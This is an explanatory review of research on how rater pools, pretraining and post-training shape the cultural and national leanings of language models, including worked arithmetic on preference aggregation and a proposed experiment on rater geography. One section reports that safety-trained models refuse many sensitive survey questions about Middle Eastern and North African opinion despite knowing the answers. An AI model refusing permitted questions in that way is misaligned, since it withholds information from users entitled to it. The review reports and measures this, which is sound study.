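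The paper reports that the models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preference scores. This figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of the two axes.

The 41% describes people's preferences only when they passed over a model's default answer, so it doesn't show that the other 59% disliked the models' answers. Americans picked Llama's default over three alternatives 61% of the time, and the preference scores exclude those choices. Excluding them was reasonable because the default usually leaned secular or towards self-expression, so including it would have given people two chances to choose that side.

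The scoring also tends to push the models towards the extremes. An answer slightly more secular than the balanced one scores 1, the same as an emphatically secular one, while people could choose the balanced answer and score 0.5. The survey is good evidence that models lean in a common direction, but weaker evidence about how many people this serves badly, because portability depends on whether people find an answer acceptable, which they were not asked.

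### Answers that raters never see

A preference label holds no information about answers the rater never saw. If raters are shown four condolence messages and all four are secular, adding devout raters would not help much, because the reward model would only learn which secular message they disliked least.

Developers usually generate candidate answers independently, with some randomness in word choice. Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged across the models, only 15% of sets of four contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, since a model can vary its wording a great deal while expressing the same values.

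Showing raters more answers would be an inefficient solution. If each answer independently has probability *p* of being traditional, the chance that a set of *k* answers includes at least one is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a set of four answers includes a traditional one 15% of the time, *p* must be about 4%. At that rate, a set would need 23 answers to include one 60% of the time. Real prompts vary, and 23 would not be enough for prompts where a model almost never gives a traditional answer.

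The researchers' solution was negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely to appear in the same set. They told a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without specifying which. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60% and the share with a survival-oriented one to 53%.

One prompt was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" Under ordinary sampling, all four of GPT-4o's answers began with "Of course!" and most asked what was on the user's mind. When the researchers asked for variety, one answer suggested that the user might need a break or some human connection, another offered to talk through the task, and a third proposed working on it for just five minutes.

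The models could evidently write such answers, but rarely did so by default. When they were asked for variety, two sets in five still had no traditional answer. Asking for variety also relies on the model's own idea of what traditional people want, so a devout rater in Manila might find the religious condolence clumsy and choose the secular one for that reason.

### What varied answers did for training

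Zhang and colleagues tested whether missing options affect training, using about 6,000 opening prompts from PRISM, the collection of rated conversations described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). They prepared three sets of candidate answers: ordinary samples from Llama, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and deliberately varied answers from Llama. A judge model then picked the answers that best fitted a target value, such as traditional values, and the team trained Llama models on those choices.

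The table shows how often the judge found the trained model's answers closer to the target value than the original model's. A result of 50% means training made no difference. The figures are for the larger of two Llama models, trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

| Target value | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, ordinary sampling | One model, varied answers |
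|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

Using 21 models instead of one barely helped, because their answers mostly reflected the same values. The team tried four methods, two model sizes and four target values, and varied answers gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations. The exception was steering the smaller model towards survival values with examples in its prompt.

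On 120 comparisons labelled by hand, this version of the judge scored 85.8% for the traditional-secular axis and 78.3% for the other, with half marks when only the judge or only the human labeller called a tie. Because the same judge chose the training answers and evaluated the results, the experiment tests whether a model can learn the judge's preferences. With ordinary candidate answers, the model mostly could not, even though the judge applied the same standard throughout. No people rated the retrained model's answers, so the experiment does not show that traditional users would prefer it. Zhang and colleagues consider their evidence for varied answers weaker than their evidence against ordinary sampling because they tested only these two axes.

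The team then used varied answers to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters from the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten raters judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where raters disagree about the same answers. Training separate reward models for different groups requires this kind of data.

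These raters are less representative than the people in the survey. They needed some English, 69% of the Indian raters were men, and half of the French raters had at least started a graduate degree. The instructions for generating the ready-made prompts also ruled out emotional health and politics. Raters could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but that makes it harder to compare how different people judged the same answer.

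### Conversations with people from 75 countries

PRISM has fewer participants but covers more countries. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific. Each participant sent an opening message to up to four models at once and scored every reply on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In some conversations, the researchers encouraged participants to discuss their values or something controversial.

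The ranking of the 21 models varied by region. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. But random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings, so some of these shifts may be chance. Some may also reflect differences in what people in each region asked about. Americans brought up abortion more than people in any other region, and some models did much better on controversial subjects than on ordinary ones.

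Kirk and colleagues report that people who asked the same question still differed in which answers they preferred. In one such group, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Participants in the representative US sample also disagreed. When they saw replies from four models, even the most popular model was their first choice only 45% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance.

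Kirk and colleagues also simulated small groups of Americans choosing a model for everyone. A model chosen by 100 white participants was worse for people who were not white than one chosen by 100 representative participants, even though its average rating across the whole population was higher. A developer who hired only Americans could therefore still miss the tastes of many Americans, and the average rating would not show this.

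Age may divide people's preferences among AI models more than ethnicity or politics does. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) introduced HUMAINE, in which 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models in conversations of their own choosing. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The French model Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups.

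HUMAINE covers only two countries, both English-speaking and Western, so it cannot show how large national differences are by comparison. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a later HUMAINE release with 174,000 votes, but it also examines differences by ethnicity and politics rather than country.

### How cleaning the data hides disagreement

Recruiting raters from many countries does not guarantee that their disagreements remain in the data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes about 40,000 comparisons that the chipmaker Nvidia collected from over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. A companion dataset of written feedback, *HelpSteer3* (2025), came from over 7,000 raters in more than 80 countries.

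The pool was less balanced than those totals suggest. For general requests, 57% of the raters were in the US, and the UK, Canada and Australia brought the total to 88%. The coding raters were more spread out, with 20% in India and 15% in Egypt, but a rater's cultural or religious views seldom affect which code they prefer. Most raters for the multilingual part came from outside the English-speaking countries, but they judged prompts in their own languages, so their labels can't be used to compare how people in different countries would rate the same answer.

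Three to five people rated each pair of answers on a scale from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better". Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the pair if those three were still far apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that a rater had missed something important. Suppose three raters call a secular condolence "better" than a religious one and two say the opposite. The filter keeps only the three matching ratings, so the published data shows perfect agreement. If only three people had rated the pair and split two to one, it would be dropped.

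This filter makes sense for catching mistakes in a chemistry answer, but it makes the dataset's high agreement score (0.89 out of 1) almost useless as evidence of how much people agreed before the cleaning. Under the guidelines, raters also had to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice and anything unsafe, which removed many subjects on which values might matter.

Instructions can hide differences of taste as well. The earlier *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) examined the reasons raters gave for their choices. About 90% mentioned criteria similar to the dataset's own, such as correctness and clarity, while only 5.9% mentioned style. The paper attributes this to its guidance to focus on substance. Raters may have followed that guidance, or they may have preferred the warmer reply and then justified their choice in the terms the client wanted.

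### Qualities people share and qualities they dispute

Accuracy is the strongest candidate for a quality that people value everywhere. Before talking to any model, PRISM's participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89, with little spread. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged only 54, with ratings spread widely on both sides. But these ratings were only weakly related to how participants later explained their choices of actual replies. Someone can sincerely rate accuracy highly and still choose a charming answer that contains a mistake.

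Following instructions is a plausible second candidate, because people in any country who ask for a table presumably want one. HelpSteer3's raters favoured answers that followed the prompt's instructions, but doing so was part of their guidelines, so the direct evidence is weaker than it looks. In a fair test, raters in several countries would choose between an answer that follows a slightly unwise request and one that politely suggests something better.

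People may agree less about how long an answer should be. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on their English data and another on the multilingual data, then tested how well each could pick out the correct answer. When both answers were short, each model was right about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, the English model's accuracy fell to 60% and the multilingual model's to 78%. The English-language raters may have liked long answers more than the other raters did, but the two groups also worked for different companies on different prompts, which could also explain the gap.

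Evidence on tone is mixed. *CompanionSim* (2026) tested how people in four countries, including the US, the UK and Nigeria, reacted when a chatbot behaved like a companion. Nigerians gave higher ratings overall, but the effect of companion-like behaviour on ratings did not differ significantly between countries. Nigerians may therefore rate more generously without having different preferences, although the study could have missed a real difference. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), however, concludes that making a chatbot more humanlike affects engagement and trust differently around the world.

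People may also disagree about whether they want comfort from a chatbot at all. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries about using chatbots for emotional support. The British were the most positive, followed by Americans, while people in mainland Europe were less positive and the Dutch least of all. A chatbot's condolences, however worded, might therefore be less welcome if the bereaved user were in Amsterdam rather than London. But the study measured attitudes to chatbots in general, so it does not show whether Dutch mourners would prefer different wording.

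Raters often could not say which model was safer or more ethical. In HUMAINE, 65% of comparisons on "trust, ethics and safety" ended in a tie, compared with 10% when raters chose an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become equally safe or that ordinary conversations rarely test safety. These ties are not evidence that Americans and Britons share ethical standards.

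None of these studies isolates directness, such as whether people want a chatbot to tell them bluntly that their business plan is bad. Evidence on religion and family advice is nearly as thin. The traditional end of Zhang and colleagues' axis combines faith with deference to authority, national pride and close ties to parents, so researchers cannot tell from a person's score which of these they wanted. Someone may want a chatbot to respect her parents' wishes but not to offer religious advice. To find out whether countries differ on either preference, researchers would need to vary one at a time and show the same answers to people in each country.

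## Tracing the rater pool's views into the trained model

Raters in different countries sometimes label the same material differently, and the documented rater pools come from only a few countries. Many models lean towards Western opinion. These facts don't show that the raters caused the lean, because it could instead have come from pretraining text, example answers, labels from other models or a company's own rules.

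### How training handles a divided rater pool

Suppose 80% of a rater pool come from a population that picks a secular condolence (answer A) over a religious one (answer B) nine times in ten, and the other 20% come from a population that picks A one time in ten. If everyone labels equally often, A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the best-fitting scores put A ahead by the natural logarithm of 0.74/0.26, or about 1.05 points. If the minority had supplied all the labels, A would have been about 2.2 points behind.

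The table repeats the calculation for other mixes. The last column estimates how often the model would write A instead of B after optimisation.

| Raters from the population that prefers A | Comparisons A wins | A's score advantage | A's share after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | +2.20 | Over 99.9% |
| 80% | 74% | +1.05 | Over 99.9% |
| 60% | 58% | +0.32 | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
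| 20% | 26% | −1.05 | Under 0.1% |
| 0% | 10% | −2.20 | Under 0.1% |

When two populations with strong, opposing preferences make up equal shares of the rater pool, the reward model learns no preference. A pool of raters who had no preference would produce the same scores.

The last column comes from the ideal solution to the optimisation problem, in which the scores multiply the odds the model started with:

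$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P_0(A)}{P_0(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

Here *P*₀ and *P* are the probabilities of an answer before and after optimisation, and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting point. The table assumes even odds at the start and a β of 0.1, which turns a 60% majority among the raters into 96% of the model's answers. If β were 1, the pool with an 80% majority would produce a model that writes A 74% of the time, exactly as often as the raters chose it. The reward model still partly reflects the minority's choices, but optimisation can nearly eliminate their effect. Real training usually stops short of the ideal solution, so the true effect is probably milder.

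The formula also shows why nobody can infer the raters' views from a finished model alone. Suppose a model wrote secular rather than religious condolences nine times in ten before optimisation, and the raters then chose the religious version in 74% of comparisons. With β at 1, the finished model would still write secular condolences about 76% of the time.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a general result about using one reward model for a divided population. Let η be the share of the labels that come from group *u*. Let φ* be the reward model's parameters after fitting everyone's labels, and φ*ᵤ the parameters that would fit the group's labels alone. The distance between them has a minimum:

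$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u^* \rVert \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta)}{4D}$$

The term ε measures how far the group's preferences differ from those of other groups, and *D* limits the size of the features that represent an answer. In the condolence example, ε is 0.8, so the numerator is 0.64 for the minority and 0.16 for the majority. A second theorem shows that the optimised model must fall short, by the group's own standards, of a model tuned for the group. The minimum shortfall is again proportional to ε(1 − η).

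Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, meaning that one reward model cannot be ideal for groups that want different things. It does not show that the shortfall is large, or that a group would find the answers unacceptable, which is what matters for portability. Their experiment with film reviews is more worrying. A majority cared about positive sentiment and a minority about brevity. The model learned to write very positive text but not to keep it short, although a short, positive review would have satisfied both groups.

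Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue for a stronger limit in *Position*, saying that no feasible training method can both closely represent a global population and remain reliable under attack or in changed conditions. But their definition of representation is weak because it requires only an accurate estimate of people's average satisfaction. A model could meet this definition while pleasing 80% of people and offending the rest. They also say developers typically collect 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, but Anthropic's dataset for its first assistant contained about 162,000.

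These theorems apply to any division among raters, whatever its source. Raters from a single American city could divide over prayer in the same way, so the theorems explain how a majority wins but don't show that the majority's country matters.

### Values inherited from pretraining

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, and it can keep some of that model's values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten published reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every possible one-word answer. Llama-based reward models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement and freedom, and Gemma-based ones to words about love, family and friendship.

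The published models had learned from different datasets, so the team also trained its own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical labels and settings. The gap between the two sets of models was widest at the start of training, narrowed over roughly the first third, then levelled off without closing. More labels helped, but largely offsetting the difference took about 100,000 comparisons or more. When the team added Alibaba's Qwen as a third starting point, a gap remained even after 100,000 comparisons.

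Differences between raters cannot explain these gaps, because both models in each pair learned from the same labels. The developer's country cannot explain the gap between Llama and Gemma either, since Meta and Google are both American. The team's starting models had already had some post-training, but versions with only pretraining differed in the same way. One-word answers are a narrow test of values, but a developer who collects 20,000 comparisons in Manila may still end up with a reward model that partly reflects the values of the language model it was built from.

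Pretraining can also leave a national bias that later training reduces. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) measured bias between rival claimants in models' answers about territorial disputes. The base model BLOOM scored 94.2, while BLOOMZ, an instruction-trained version of the same size, scored 37.1.

### Comparing models with national opinion

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset built at Anthropic that researchers often use to measure a model's national leanings. Its 2,556 multiple-choice questions come from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys (2,203) and the World Values Survey (353). For each question, the dataset gives the share of people in each surveyed country who chose each answer.

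The researchers put the same questions to a model and record the probability it assigns to each answer. They then compare the model's probabilities, *P*ₘ, with the country's shares, *P*꜀:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D(P_m \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(P_c \,\|\, M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_m + P_c)$$

The square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance. *M* is the average of the two distributions, and *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from that average. With logarithms to base 2, similarity runs from 0 for distributions with no overlap to 1 for identical ones. A country's score is its average similarity over all the questions.

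One survey question is whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. If those had been the only two answers, the model's similarity to the US would be about 0.55, and to Russia about 0.22. The model is closer to Americans but still matches them poorly, because it puts almost all its probability on one answer to a question that divides them.

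Overall, the model's answers were most similar to opinion in the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of their speakers. Naming a country shifted the answers towards that country's opinions, but sometimes produced a caricature. When asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9%, but only about 31% of Russians chose that answer.

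Durmus and colleagues suspected that the lean came from mostly English pretraining text and from human feedback given mainly by North Americans. But they found that varying the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. If the raters had caused the lean, more training on their labels should have strengthened it, unless a small amount was enough to produce the full effect. Anthropic's written principles also encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the US, but the lean evidently remained.

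### What changes during post-training

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, used similar comparisons to follow models through several stages of training. They studied nine models built on Llama 2 or Mistral 7B, both now old, using the 245 questions that people in all seven of their countries had answered. The base version of Llama 2 was 0.3 points closer to American than to Jordanian opinion, and Llama 2 Chat was 4.5 points closer. The gap with China rose from 1.4 to 3.1 points, and a 2.5-point gap in Nigeria's favour became a 3.5-point gap in America's. The other chat models showed similar trends. Their agreement with Germany and Australia did not change significantly relative to the US.

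Ryan and colleagues also tested how well the models understood American, Indian and Nigerian English. Each model read transcripts of a game in which one player helps another guess a secret word, and had to work out the word. The accuracy gap between dialects grew from about 1 percentage point before post-training to as much as 17.1 afterwards, though the base models were right only about 5–8% of the time in every dialect, which left little room for a gap. Supervised training on example answers improved Mistral's accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Preference training had a much smaller effect.

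Finally, the team examined a reward model called Starling. They took 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag, and had Starling score each country as the answer. On average, Starling scored 99.4% of other countries below the US. Its ranking of the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' own ranking. Yet the language model trained with Starling did not adopt its ranking, and still ranked countries much as other Mistral models did. Ryan and colleagues think this is because the training prompts rarely included questions of this kind, so Starling's bias had little chance to affect the model.

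Only one of the four chat models, Llama 2 Chat, learned from human preference labels. The other three, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr, learned from GPT-4's feedback. Human raters therefore did not push those three towards American opinion by choosing between their answers, but they may have done so indirectly, by shaping GPT-4 or the chatbots that wrote some of the example answers. Meta has not released the version of Llama 2 Chat trained on example answers but not yet on preference labels, so outsiders cannot separate the effects of the two. Ryan and colleagues leave causal tests to later research.

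### Seven companies and their home countries

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared base and chat versions of seven more models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. Their scenarios described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace. The model had to say which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. They repeated each scenario with the countries swapped. Of 79 scenarios, they kept the 31 in which models usually named the other country when asked the opposite question, since a real preference should produce that pattern.

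They measured preferences in log-odds, where +1 means that a model favours China by about 2.7 to 1 and zero is neutral. In English, the four Chinese models scored as follows.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

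All three Western models moved against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Six of the seven models therefore shifted towards their developer's country or region. Seven coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight (p = 0.125). A test that also uses the size of each shift gives p = 0.032, but the sample is only seven companies.

For the Western companies, "towards the developer" oddly includes any move against China. The French company Mistral's chat model scored −1.46 on favouring France when the scenarios were in English, and preferred France only when they were in French. Mistral's scores are also hard to interpret because, in English, the model put only 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers.

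Qwen provides the best evidence that post-training introduced a preference. Its base version answered the questions clearly and was close to neutral, while the chat version favoured China by about 18 to 1. The chat version also preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one called Bretherland. The preference was much weaker when Qwen could explain its reasoning first, with its score falling to +0.84 and its final choices almost evenly balanced.

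The design cannot support the title's claim that "the humans" are responsible, because it compares each model before and after all of post-training, which can include example answers, human labels, AI labels and safety training. Even if no rater preferred China, someone at Alibaba may have chosen material that favoured it, or the preference may be a side effect of something unrelated. "Not the data" is also misleading, since post-training is mostly training on more data.

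Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they cannot tell which component was responsible or whether companies intended the result. They also cannot rule out that some base models had leanings that multiple-choice questions did not reveal. GLM's supposed base version behaved so differently from the other base models that it may already have been trained on some instruction data.

### Example answers and preference labels

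In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) set out to separate two of these components by training Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and testing them at many points during training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Training on example answers changed the models quickly. When the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral answer barely rose, but that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts matched the leanings of the datasets, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca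 ones were supportive.

Developers chose both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat is so neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to avoid taking sides. One company's decision about how its chatbot should handle controversy can thus carry over to another company's model through example answers, regardless of what the second company's raters think.

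Preference training had less effect. The team used UltraFeedback, which contains AI feedback, and human labels from Anthropic's first assistant, many of them from raters in the US. Neither dataset changed the models' stances on abortion much. In both, the preferred and rejected answers usually took a similar position and differed mainly in style or length.

However, "minimal" understates some of the results. On climate change, one method of training on UltraFeedback raised support by 0.27 and another by 0.20, both more than Alpaca's effect on immigration. These figures cover different topics, so they can't be used to rank the two stages reliably, but they show that ordinary preference data can change a model's stance.

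Bhatia and colleagues then generated 9,453 pairs of answers that clearly took opposite sides. When they trained a model with direct preference optimisation, a common method, labels favouring the supportive answers raised its support for immigration by 0.53. With a method that used a separate reward model and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, support barely changed whichever side the labels favoured. Weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. Raters' opinions can therefore reach a model through preference labels, but only if the answers differ in values and the training method allows the model's views to shift.

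### Less cultural material in later stages

For preference labels to carry raters' norms into a model, the prompts must also be ones where those norms matter. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag cultural content, such as festivals, food, social customs and values, in 5.6 million samples from various datasets. Four widely used datasets illustrate the different stages of training.

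| Stage | Dataset | Samples with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65% |
| Example answers | Dolci Instruct | 12% |
| Preference training | UltraFeedback | 18% |
| Training in reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

The later datasets contain less cultural material largely because they concentrate on technical subjects. Mathematics made up about 42% of the Dolci samples and 89% of the OpenThoughts samples. Post-training data need not be so technical. Cultural content appeared in 68% of the samples in Aya, a dataset that volunteers wrote in many languages, and in half of those in PRISM.

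The comparison with pretraining probably exaggerates the drop. The team sampled 10,000 documents per language for most languages and 100,000 for English, so its pretraining sample was far more multilingual than ordinary web text. The team also tagged whole documents from pretraining but only the prompts from later stages. A prompt that says "my father died on Sunday" would probably count as having no cultural content, even though a good reply depends heavily on culture.

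The tags are also uncertain. The model's agreement with the majority of human taggers on cultural content was 0.27 out of 1 in English and 0.61 in Hindi. An error of a few points could easily reverse the order of Dolci and UltraFeedback, but could not explain the difference between 65% and 0.8%.

A shortage of cultural material gives later training fewer opportunities to change a model's existing leanings, such as the Starling model's opinions about countries, but it does not by itself make a model more American. How developers present the material also matters. Cohere's *The Culture Funnel* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that adding tags describing the cultural content of existing samples improved a model's results on a test of social norms by 8%. The gain did not require a new rater pool, because the samples themselves were unchanged.

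### Refusals and company policy

A model may also reflect a company's rules about which subjects to avoid. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on 864 survey questions covering opinion in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 29 of the questions as especially sensitive, on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of these, compared with 12.4% of harmless questions, such as those about the importance of family.

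When a model refused to answer, the researchers used the probabilities it had assigned to the permitted answers at the start of its reply to calculate what it would have answered, then compared the result with the national average. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, these calculated answers scored 0.718 and the answers that models gave freely scored 0.690. Zahraei and colleagues call this the alignment veto, because a model appears to have learned something about local opinion that safety training prevents it from expressing.

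The difference of 0.028 is small, and it is between questions that models refused and questions they answered. The difference in average scores did not hold on a broader set of 222 sensitive questions. Refused and answered questions may also differ in ways that make some easier to predict.

Changes during training are stronger evidence that refusals can hide what a model has learned. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after learning from example answers, 18.6% after preference training, and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 0.599 to 0.670 and then stayed about the same. The final stage rewards answers that a program can check, so raters' cultural preferences are unlikely to have directly caused the last increase in refusals. In a separate test, the researchers could move the refusal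 rate from 0% to 100% by altering models' internal activity along a direction linked to refusal.

Excess refusal depended more on how companies trained their models than on the models' size. It was highest in ALLaM, an Arabic-focused model, so a regional focus does not guarantee fewer refusals. GPT-5 had almost none and was the most accurate on sensitive questions. Company policy is a plausible explanation for these differences, but the study did not isolate its effect.

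Removing refusals would not correct every mismatch. Of the 29 sensitive questions, 11 fit the pattern of a hidden but fairly accurate answer. Another nine, mostly about gender equality, were answered readily, but the answers differed substantially from local opinion. A model can also predict local opinion accurately without endorsing it, and a company may have good reasons to prevent that endorsement.

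### Isolating the effect of rater geography

Reward models agree more with people in some regions than in others. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compared nine reward models with the choices of PRISM's participants. The gap in agreement between the best- and worst-matched regions ranged from 2.7 to 8.1 percentage points and was statistically significant for eight of the nine models. Gaps between religious groups were larger, at 7.8 to 16.1 points, though some of these groups were probably small enough for chance to affect the results.

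Li and colleagues suggest that the uneven geography of rater pools may be responsible, but they did not test this. People in different regions also asked PRISM's models different questions, and some questions may have had more predictable answers. Two reward models built on Mistral had regional gaps of 8.1 and 5.1 points, which suggests that preference data matters as well as the starting model, but does not show that the raters' location made the difference.

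*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) comes closer to the right experiment. Researchers collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany, then trained models on the preferences of different social groups. The resulting models behaved differently, so changing who does the rating can change a model. The main differences it reports between raters are by gender, politics and ethnicity. For example, men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Those results do not show how much a rater's country matters.

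To isolate the effect of rater geography, researchers could recruit one pool of raters in the US and another in the Philippines, with similar mixes of age, gender and education. Both pools would judge the same pairs of answers in English, under the same instructions and for pay of similar local value. Some prompts should concern subjects such as bereavement and family duty, and the two answers in each pair should express clearly different values. The researchers would then train two copies of the same model, one on each pool's labels, and keep everything else the same.

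The models would differ a little even if country made no difference, because any two groups of raters disagree. The researchers should therefore also split each country's pool in half at random, train a model on each half, and repeat the training several times. Rater geography would matter only to the extent that models from different countries differed more than models from two halves of the same country. New raters in both countries could judge the models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

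A further test would be to replace American raters with Filipino ones in stages. If the pooling arithmetic is a good guide, the reward model's scores should move gradually, but the trained model's answers could change abruptly near the point where the majority switches.

The experiment would need many labels, since Christian and colleagues found that a starting model's values can persist through tens of thousands of comparisons. At Lambert's estimate of one to ten dollars per label, two pools of 100,000 labels would cost between $200,000 and $2 million. Collecting two separate halves of that size for each pool would double the cost. Researchers can't randomly assign people to countries, so even this experiment couldn't isolate the effect of culture. It would measure the effect of recruiting raters in a particular country, which is more useful to a developer deciding where to hire.

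Repeating the experiment with a different starting model, different example answers or an AI judge would show how the raters' influence compares with these other causes. Running it under both loose and strict instructions would also test whether detailed guidelines reduce the difference between countries.

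## Deciding which norms should apply everywhere

Suppose researchers ran that experiment and found that models trained on Filipino labels console mourners differently from models trained on American ones. A developer would still have to decide which model to offer in Manila and whether it would also suit Chicago, because measuring a disagreement between two populations doesn't determine whose norm a model should follow.

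### What a rater's judgement is for

The answer depends partly on why designers consult raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about something the designers don't know. Or they may have authority, so that their decision gives the designers a reason to comply even when the designers disagree with it.

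A rater in Manila might have to judge whether a joke about a saint is too offensive for a chatbot to tell. If her role is to extend the designers' judgment, she should guess what they would say, and they can overrule her when she guesses wrong. If her role is to provide evidence, she should report whether the joke does harm, or whether people around her would take offence. If she has authority, she and her fellow raters decide.

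If raters only extend the designers' judgement, a pool from a few countries may be acceptable, because the raters aren't meant to represent humanity. Coyne sees InstructGPT this way, because OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened raters for agreement with them. One can still ask what entitles the designers to decide. Coyne gives companies a good deal of freedom over style, since they have an interest in how their own products talk, but thinks that leaving politically contested questions to a few designers risks elitism and paternalism. Extending the designers' judgement can also require local raters, because designers who want a model to avoid whatever Filipinos find offensive need people who know what that is.

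If raters' judgments are treated as evidence, a narrow pool is a problem because those judgments are not independent. Condorcet's jury theorem, which Coyne cites, shows why this matters. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of correctly judging whether a reply is harmful. If their errors are independent, a majority of 101 raters will be right about 98% of the time. If they all learned the same view from the same source and always agree, the majority will be right no more often than a single rater. If a common prejudice lowers each rater's chance to 40% and their errors are otherwise independent, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time, and adding more raters with the same prejudice will make it less accurate.

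Agreement among similar raters is weak evidence that they are right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example from primatology, where researchers explained social hierarchies mainly through the behaviour of males until more women entered the field and noticed what the females were doing. According to Coyne, a developer needs raters who roughly mirror a community to learn what it thinks, but a wide range of raters to learn what harms people, because those exposed to a harm may be the only ones who notice it, even if they are few.

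If raters have authority, a narrow pool lacks legitimacy, because signing up with Upwork doesn't give anyone the right to decide for others. Coyne suggests that a group of raters could have some authority if it were a random or representative sample of the population, like a small legislature, and if the designers agreed to be bound by its decisions. The documented pools meet neither condition.

Coyne does not settle which population the sample should represent. A hundred people chosen at random worldwide would include about 18 Indians, four Americans and one or two Filipinos. That group might be fair for choosing a rule for everyone, but it would be poorly suited to deciding how a chatbot should console someone in Manila. A developer therefore has to know how widely a norm should apply before choosing who sets it.

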